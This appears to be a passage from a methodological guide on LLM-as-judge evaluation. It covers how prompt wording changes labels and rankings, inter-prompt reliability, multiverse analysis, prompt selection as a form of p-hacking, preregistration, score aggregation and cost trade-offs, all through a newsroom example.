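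The human benchmark was fairly low because the coders had no training and did not discuss difficult cases. The result therefore shows that models match people who work from written instructions alone, which is easier than matching a trained team.

In a separate experiment, the researchers divided the prompt into six components and included or omitted each one, which gave 2⁶ = 64 versions. They ran all 64 on seven open models. The next table shows how much each component raised average agreement with the human coders.

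| Component | Gain in agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rules for classifying texts | 3.1 |
| Standard wording for the labels | 1.6 |
| A role for the model | 1.3 |
| A definition of the topic | 0.6 |
| A request to reason step by step | 0.6 |
| A description of the study and its data | 0.3 |

Explicit rules helped the most, though the average gain across models and tasks was small. A rule that resolves a serious ambiguity may help far more. When the researchers clarified the instructions for one task about political and military content, agreement among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The coders relabelled the same texts, so memory may have contributed, but several models also improved, and they had no memory of the first round. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

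The labels were fairly stable across the 64 prompts when the text was clear. For six of the seven models, two prompts chosen at random gave different labels on about 4% to 11% of the texts that all three coders labelled alike, and on 11% to 24% of the texts that divided the coders. The seventh, an older model called Mistral 7B, was about equally unstable on both. Changes between prompts can therefore help researchers find texts whose labels the instructions leave unclear.

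This need not conflict with the finding that a third of conclusions may be wrong, because the two studies measured different things. Nakamura and colleagues compared labels across the 64 prompts and did not test whether the conclusions of the 14 studies would change. A model's labels can agree with people's labels as well as people agree with one another and still produce a different regression result. Two human coders whose agreement is only 0.61 could easily reach different conclusions too, and an error rate of 31% would be less alarming if human teams contradicted one another in, say, a quarter of such tests.

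Baumann and colleagues count a mismatch between a model and a person as the model's error, while Nakamura and colleagues think it often reflects an ambiguous text or rule. Ambiguity probably can't explain all the wrong conclusions in the larger study, because the researchers removed texts on which annotators disagreed. But it may explain some, because many tasks had only one annotator per text, so the researchers could not detect disagreement.

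Ambiguity can also undermine a conclusion even when the labels are good. Nakamura and colleagues reanalysed 4,525 passages from United Nations speeches to find out which countries present climate change as a security issue. They reviewed 200 passages by hand and found that 24 were ambiguous. To calculate a range for each regression coefficient, they gave the ambiguous passages the labels that would make the coefficient lowest, then the labels that would make it highest. Different defensible labels could reverse a coefficient's sign.

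This is a worst case, since ambiguous passages are unlikely to all shift the result in the same direction. But the usual methods gave much narrower intervals because they assumed that every passage had one correct label.

### Agreement between prompts

In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) proposes that researchers report "inter-prompt reliability", much as they already report agreement between human coders. The researcher writes several prompts with the same meaning, labels the same texts with each, and calculates the share of texts on which each pair of prompts agrees. The average over all pairs shows how consistent the labels are. The standard deviation shows whether some pairs agree much less than others.

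Liu tested 20 prompts per task on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. In the first task, the models sorted 500 questions by the type of answer they called for, such as a number or a person. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the prompt, and Llama's from 39.2% to 75.6%. In the second, they rated 1,200 political statements on a six-level scale of truthfulness, and the average closeness to the correct rating hardly varied between prompts. Liu concludes that tasks based on factual knowledge are more stable than tasks based on interpretation.

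The results don't clearly support that conclusion. The closeness measure gives partial credit for a rating only a level or two away, which hides many changes. When Liu counted only exact matches, pairs of prompts agreed on 46% to 71% of the statements. On the question-sorting task, GPT-4o mini's average was also 71%, so the factual task was no more stable by this measure. The standard deviation was lower on the factual task, but that only means the rate of disagreement was similar from one pair of prompts to another.

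Liu recommends labelling each text with several prompts and taking the majority label. For GPT-4o mini on the question-sorting task, this raised average agreement from 71% with single prompts to 95% with groups of ten. Part of the increase may come from overlap between groups, since two random groups of ten from the same 20 prompts share five on average. Liu also warns that a majority vote can reinforce an error that most of the prompts share.

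Inter-prompt reliability is easy to calculate and needs no human labels, but like agreement with people, it can miss disagreements that change the result. In the newsroom's comparison of politics and sport, two prompts could agree on 97.5% of labels and still differ by five percentage points on the result, if all their disagreements concerned sports summaries. A researcher who plans to run a statistical test should therefore repeat the test under each prompt.

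### Running every defensible analysis

Multiverse analysis extends this idea to every choice in a study. Researchers list the defensible options for each choice, discard combinations that make no sense, and run the analysis with all the rest. They usually plot the estimates from lowest to highest, with marks underneath showing which choices produced each one. If the newsroom had three prompts, two judges and two ways of selecting articles, it would have 12 estimates of the difference between politics and sport.

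Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, applied the method to a study of German politicians. The original researchers had used a language model to label sentences that convey communion, meaning warmth and concern for others, and found more of them among politicians from left-leaning parties. Linde and colleagues varied the labelling method, the training data, the sample of sentences and the statistical model, in 960 combinations. Of these, 288 used a language model with a prompt, and the rest used older kinds of text classifier.

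Most of the estimates pointed in the same direction as the original finding. But with a smaller sample of 300 sentences from each party, most of the intervals included zero, so those analyses could not rule out that there was no difference. Some language models also gave consistently lower estimates than other labelling methods.

The analysis also showed that some models often failed to return a usable label, which a single successful run would have hidden. One model failed on more than half of the sentences. Failures were more common for some parties than others, so missing labels could bias the comparison in the same way as wrong ones. Researchers should therefore report the failure rate for each group as well as the overall rate.

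The study provides little evidence about wording because Linde and colleagues did not vary the phrasing systematically. Their prompts differed in whether they described the model as an expert coder, gave examples, or offered a "none" category.

A poor selection of combinations can decide the result of a multiverse analysis in advance, so adding more doesn't necessarily make it more informative. The same is true of prompt variants. Linde and colleagues recommend a limited set of important choices, vetted by people who know the subject. They also use separate plots for analyses that answer different questions, so the newsroom shouldn't mix prompts that define "misleading" in different ways.

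Counting significant results can also mislead. The newsroom's 12 estimates all come from the same articles, so if 10 are significant, they aren't 10 independent confirmations. The size of the estimates and the choices that change them are more informative than the count.

### Choosing the prompt that gives the desired result

A researcher who can try many prompts can also keep the one that produces the desired result. Baumann and colleagues call this "LLM hacking". It resembles the older practice of p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses of the same data until one is significant, except that in LLM hacking the researcher changes the labels themselves. A researcher can do both, and readers of the paper would see only one reasonable prompt and one significant result.

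Trying more prompts produces more false positives, just as testing more pairs of systems does. With five prompts and an independent 5% chance of a false positive from each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Results from the same texts are not independent, which lowers the figure. But labelling errors can raise each prompt's false-positive rate well above 5%, as they did for GPT-4o, whose rate was 26%.

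Baumann and colleagues checked how often at least one of their combinations of model and prompt would have given a false result. They could produce a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, hide a real difference in 98.1% of cases, and reverse one in 68.3%. With only the seven best models, they could still produce a false difference in 69.7% of cases and hide a real one in 68.1%. The paper's abstract attributes these results to a handful of paraphrases, but the figures come from changing the model as well as the prompt, so they overstate what someone could do by changing the wording alone.

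The standard defence is preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated plan before they run the analysis. For a study that uses a judge, the plan should include the full prompt, the judge's exact version and settings, how to treat unreadable replies, any pass mark, and the statistical test. Researchers can still improve the prompt in a pilot, as long as they use texts that won't appear in the final test. Hiding which group each text belongs to also helps, because then nobody can see whether a revision moves the result in the desired direction.

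Fixing the prompt in advance prevents selection but doesn't prevent honest mistakes. If the newsroom registers a prompt that makes the judge miss misleading sports summaries, the newsroom will get the same false difference without having chosen it. Reporting the result under every registered variant can reveal such an error if at least one variant doesn't share it. Baumann and colleagues recommend doing both, and Linde and colleagues add that researchers should register the set of variants too, since choosing which ones to include is another way to influence the result.

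The plan should also state what the researchers will conclude if the variants disagree. For example, the newsroom could claim a difference only if all its registered prompts give estimates with the same sign and the average estimate is statistically significant. Without such a rule, it could report every result and still base its conclusion on the most convenient one.

Preregistration is easier to evade with a language model than with human coders. A researcher can try 20 prompts in an afternoon and register the one whose results they prefer as if it were the first, whereas hiring a second team of coders costs money and other people will know about it. A registration date is convincing only if the researcher didn't yet have the texts. When the texts already exist, readers can be more confident if someone with no stake in the result writes some of the variants after the researcher has registered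 the main prompt.

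## Choosing what to do after the test

When a sensitivity analysis shows that a ranking changes with the prompt, the right remedy depends on the cause. More judge calls won't settle a disagreement among the newsroom's editors about what coherence means, and more discussion won't help if the judge misapplies a rubric that the editors all understand in the same way. The most efficient way to find the cause is to do a little work on the definition and then run a small test. The editors can use the result to decide where to spend the remaining time and money.

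### The order of work

The editors start by writing down the claim they want to make, such as "program A writes the most coherent summaries", and defining coherence in a few sentences. An hour is enough, because the test will show which parts of the definition need more work. They then collect about five prompt variants and reject any that change the question.

Next, the newsroom runs a pilot, scoring the five programs' summaries of 20 articles twice under each variant. This takes 1,000 calls.

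| What the newsroom finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The claim holds under every variant | Freeze one prompt and stop |
| People also disagree about the disputed summaries | Return to the definition |
| People agree, but the judge's scores change with the wording | Average over several prompts or change the judge |
| The leading programs are nearly tied | Report a tie or a range |

If A wins clearly under all five variants, the editors can stop discussing the prompt and score the remaining articles with one fixed version. If their field has a standard prompt, they should choose that one. They should still check its scores for shuffled and padded summaries, because a stable ranking can be wrong.

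### Reading the summaries that moved

If A loses under one of the variants, the editors should read the summaries whose scores changed most between prompts, ignoring changes no larger than those between repeat runs. Two editors should separately score about 30 of these summaries without seeing the judge's scores or the names of the programs, which takes each of them about an hour at two minutes per summary. They should include a few summaries on which every variant agreed, because the judge may have made the same mistake under all of them.

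To find the part of the rubric that is causing problems, the newsroom can ask the judge for a pass or fail on each clause as well as an overall score. It can then examine the clauses whose verdicts change most often between paraphrases.

People should decide how to fix the clause, because the automatic rewrites that Han and Kim tested did not bring the judges' scores closer to experts' scores. On news summaries, rewriting the most disputed clauses led to slightly lower agreement with experts than rewriting the same number of other clauses (a Kendall's tau of 0.494, against 0.516), though the difference is within the margin of error.

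In the newsroom's example, A beats B under prompts 1 and 2 but narrowly loses under prompt 3. Suppose most of the summaries that cause this reversal come from A and stop abruptly. If one editor marks them down and the other doesn't, the definition of coherence is incomplete. Before they find out which program benefits, the editors should decide whether a coherent summary needs an ending. If it doesn't, prompt 3 is invalid because it penalises something irrelevant. If it does, the newsroom should add a line saying so to prompts 1 and 2 and repeat the pilot.

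The two editors might instead agree on the scores for these summaries, while the judge gives a 7 under one wording and a 5 under another. The newsroom can then average the judge's scores across the three prompts, which puts A ahead by 7.4 to 7.1. It can also try other judges on the summaries the editors have scored. The best replacement is the judge whose scores stay closest to the editors' under every variant, which may not be the judge whose scores change least.

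If the editors see no difference in quality between A's summaries and B's, the newsroom should call the two programs tied and report that A's lead ranged from −0.1 to 0.7. More calls to the judge might establish a small difference, but readers wouldn't notice it.

### Average, majority and plurality

You can combine scores from different prompts in several ways. Suppose five prompts give a summary 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2. The average is 3.6. What Subasic and colleagues call a "majority" vote takes the most common score, which is 4. Their "plurality" rule accepts a score only if more than half of the prompts gave it, so this summary gets no score. The two names are ordinarily used the other way round.

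Subasic and colleagues tested these rules on their three datasets with human scores. The table shows the correlation with those scores.

| Dataset | Default prompt alone | Majority | Average | Plurality | Plurality if there is one, otherwise average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

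The paper recommends plurality, but its figures for that method leave out every item without a consensus. Across its experiments, those made up 41% of items on tasks with more than two possible answers. The remaining items are probably easier, so any method would look better on them.

The last column is a fairer test because it covers the same items as the plain average. The method in that column does worse than the plain average on two of the three datasets and better on the third, Upheld. However, the paper gives the same confidence interval for both methods on Upheld, so one of them may be a misprint.

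Han and Kim's results show the same problem. On news summaries, the score shared by at least three of five judges had a tau of 0.550 with expert scores, compared with 0.501 for the average score. But at least three judges agreed on only 974 of 1,280 ratings, and Han and Kim warn that the two figures are not comparable. On a set of dialogues, where at least three judges agreed on 95% of ratings, the shared score had a lower rank correlation than the average (0.679 against 0.730).

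On two of the three datasets in the table, a majority vote over five prompts did worse than the default prompt alone. One likely reason is that voting discards information. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (Thelwall, 2025) gives an invented example in which a judge scores four articles five times each. The most common score is 3 for every article, so a majority vote ties them all. But the best article also receives a 4, and the worst receives two 2s. Averaging the scores gives 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6, which puts the articles in the right order.

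Averaging can help even with a single call, because some providers reveal how likely the judge was to give each possible score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, averaged the scores, weighting each by its probability. The weighted average matched people's preferences more often than the most likely score did in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored responses one at a time, the most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the weighted average was right on 72% of those.

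Those judges are now old, but Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also report in *JudgeMoE* that using the probabilities usually works better than taking one score. They add that the best way to combine several judges depends on the task and the judges.

Averaging is therefore the best default when ranking systems. If the judge gives yes-or-no labels under an odd number of prompts, majority and plurality are the same, because one label always has more than half the votes. An evaluator who uses plurality on a longer scale should report how many items that rule leaves out for each system, since a system with many disputed items could otherwise look better than it is.

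### Varied prompts or repeat runs

The averages in the table used five calls per item, while the default prompt used one. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from judging each item repeatedly. They did not compare five prompts with five runs of one prompt.

Thelwall made that comparison using Gemma3 27B, a mid-sized open model. It scored the research quality of 2,780 health and life science articles from 1 to 4, based on their titles and abstracts. One researcher had already scored the same articles. The 58 prompts formed 16 sets of similar wordings, such as "score this journal article" and "rate this journal article". For each set, Thelwall compared ten runs of a single wording with ten runs spread over all the wordings.

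In all 15 sets with complete data, spreading the calls across wordings beat the typical single wording, by about 0.03 in rank correlation. In 11 of them, it matched or beat the best single wording.

This test may have favoured varied prompts, because for most prompts fewer than 6% of Gemma3's scores changed between runs, which left little to gain from averaging repeated runs. For one set of prompts that invited fractional scores, 29% of scores changed between runs, and varying the wording added only 0.01. A judge whose scores already vary between runs may therefore gain less from new wordings.

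The best wording also differed between models. Prompts telling the judge to base its score on the title and abstract did badly with Gemma3 but worked best with ChatGPT 4.1-mini. Across all 58 prompts, success with one model had a correlation of −0.68 with success with the other.

For each of the five models other than Gemma3, averaging the scores from all 58 prompts gave a higher correlation with human scores than the best single prompt did. With Llama 4 Scout, single prompts had correlations from 0.03 to 0.40, and the averaged scores reached 0.45. This compares 58 calls with one, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from varying the prompt. But an evaluator without human scores can't tell good prompts from bad ones, and averaging protects against choosing a very bad one.

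Scale AI, a company that tests AI agents for businesses, uses a panel of three judges whose prompts differ slightly in wording but not in meaning. It reports that results from the same evaluation could change by 10–15% from one day to the next, and that the panel cut the variance by at least half compared with a single judge. Three runs of one prompt would cut the variance by two-thirds if their errors were independent, so this result is not evidence that different wordings help.

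Proponents of opinion fuzzing would sample much more widely. They would put 4 to 20 phrasings of each question to several models and simulate different viewpoints, such as a sceptic's or a policy analyst's. They want to study the spread of answers as well as the average. In a more speculative version, a language model is given 400 calls and uses the first 50 for a broad sample and most of the rest to investigate anything unusual.

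That could be worthwhile for one important question, such as a forecast that will guide an investment. For the newsroom's 500 summaries, it would take 200,000 calls. Simulated viewpoints are also risky in a scoring prompt because they can change the question, as the environmental activist's viewpoint did when a model compared business ideas. The proponents warn that simulated experts may not disagree as real ones do.

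### Saving calls on easy items

Subasic and colleagues propose a way to avoid running all five prompts on every item. A small classifier uses the item and the prompt to predict whether the first score will match the consensus. If it predicts a match, the judge stops after one call. Otherwise, the judge continues with the other prompts until three agree or all five have run. They report that this cuts the average from five calls per item to about two and recovers 86% of the decisions that all five prompts would give.

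The saving is probably smaller for graded scores. Their calculation is:

average calls = 0.694 × 1 + 0.306 × 4.25 = 1.99

The 0.694 is the share of stable items that the classifier stops after one call, but the calculation applies it to all items. On tasks with more than two answers, the default prompt matched the consensus on 44% of items. The classifier also wrongly stops early on 15% of the others. With these figures, only about 39% of items would stop after one call, and the average would be about three calls per item.

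This scheme would not suit the newsroom. Subasic and colleagues trained their classifier on about 370,000 examples, far more than the newsroom has. The scheme could also distort a ranking. If scoring stopped after the first prompt more often for A's summaries than for B's, the quirks of that prompt would affect A's average more.

A simpler way to save calls is to use one prompt for yes-or-no questions and several for graded scores. On yes-or-no questions, the default prompt matched the consensus 94.7% of the time, though that is partly because there are only two possible answers.

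*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes dividing a fixed number of calls so that the items whose scores vary most get more of them. This is useful when every item needs an accurate score, but it doesn't remove bias from the prompt's wording.

### Why extra votes add less than their number

Five prompts or nine judges are worth much less than five or nine independent opinions if they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes the panel was worth with this formula:

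effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Nine judges with independent errors would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Rewording the prompt for the whole panel left the correlation almost unchanged, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes made little difference.

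Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. Kohli could identify the best judge only because human labels were available. Without such labels, a panel still reduces the risk of relying on a poor judge.

Similar arithmetic limits what averaging over prompts can achieve. Suppose every prompt's scores have a correlation of r with human scores, and any two prompts' scores have a correlation of ρ with each other. If the prompts' scores are equally spread out, the average of k prompts has this correlation with human scores:

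r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

On Topical-Chat, a typical prompt had an r of about 0.48 and the average of five prompts had an r of 0.55, which implies a ρ of about 0.70. Under these assumptions, the average of ten prompts would have an r of 0.56, and adding more prompts could not raise it above about 0.57.

Averaging doesn't correct a misunderstanding that the judge has under every prompt. Suppose the editors think a summary can end on a detail, but the judge reads "leads to a clear point" as requiring a concluding sentence. If the judge takes half a point off a summary without one under all five variants, that summary's average is also half a point too low.

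An evaluator who has human scores can use them to correct judges that are consistently harsh or lenient. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, a plain average of ten judges explained 50% of the variation in preference scores, and a learned combination explained 58%. Adding systematic biases to the judges' scores reduced the plain average's explanatory power by up to 40%, while the learned combination stayed fairly stable. However, the preference scores came from language models playing different characters, so the learned weights may not suit real readers.

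Averaging is also the wrong remedy when people disagree about the definition. If one editor's prompt ranks A first and another's ranks B first, the average measures neither editor's idea of coherence. The newsroom should report both results or agree on a definition.

### Expert hours or judge calls

If three editors each spend four hours agreeing on a definition, scoring a sample and revising the rubric, the work costs $720 at $60 an hour.

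The judge is Claude Opus 5.5, which costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). If each summary takes 400 input tokens and 100 output tokens, one call costs $0.0036. Scoring all 500 summaries once costs $1.80, and scoring them twice under each of five prompts costs $18. These figures are realistic for short texts. Han and Kim paid $236.69 for 129,770 judge requests, or about a fifth of a cent each, using several cheaper models and discounted batch prices.

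The editors' half-day costs as much as scoring every summary 400 times, so the newsroom should test a few variants before it calls a long meeting. But spending the whole $720 on calls would be wasteful, because averaging adds little after the first five or ten prompts. If the editors disagree about the disputed summaries, the money is better spent on their time.

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) compares a clearer prompt with extra calls on a test in which the judge must score the best of four responses highest. Adding one sentence about what matters for each type of question, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7% at almost no cost. Averaging eight runs of the original prompt raised it to 81.5% at five times the cost, and doing both raised it to 83.6%. Most of the gain from repetition came from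 the first three runs.

The test overstates how much extra runs would help the newsroom's ranking, because it counts a tie for first place as a mistake. Averaging eight runs cut the share of ties from 20.4% to 4.5%, but ties on single articles hardly matter when the newsroom compares averages over 100 articles.

The balance changes when the texts are long. Suppose the newsroom is instead comparing five AI research agents, and each of the 500 items is a 200,000-token transcript. One call with 500 tokens of output costs $0.81.

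| Items | One run over all 500 | Ten runs (five prompts, twice each) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | $1.80 | $18 |
| Transcripts | $405 | $4,050 |
| Transcripts with caching | $505 | $730 |

Without caching, the editors' half-day costs less than two runs over the transcripts. The newsroom should settle the definition first, then test the five prompts on 40 transcripts, which costs $324 for ten runs.

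With caching, the provider stores the transcript after the first call and charges less to reuse it. On Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store input and $0.20 per million to reuse it. The transcript has to come before the scoring prompt, so that the stored part stays the same when the prompt's wording changes, and the calls have to be close together in time. The provider stores only the input, so repeat runs still produce new answers.

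With caching, ten runs over all the transcripts cost about as much as the editors' half-day, and the test on 40 transcripts costs only $58. A newsroom can therefore afford a sensitivity analysis even for long texts if it plans the analysis before the first run. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports a real cost of this kind, an average of about $0.60 to check one benchmark task using Claude Opus 4.7 with heavy caching.

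Long transcripts make human scoring expensive too. A person would need about ten hours to read 200,000 tokens, so one careful reading would cost $600. The editors can still use short excerpts and handmade cases to agree on a definition. They can ask the judge to quote the passages it relied on when they investigate a disputed score, though they may miss evidence the judge overlooked.

Careful agreement is better value if the newsroom will use the same definition many times. The half-day costs $72 per evaluation when spread over ten evaluations, whereas with sensitivity analysis the newsroom has to pay for extra judge calls in every evaluation.
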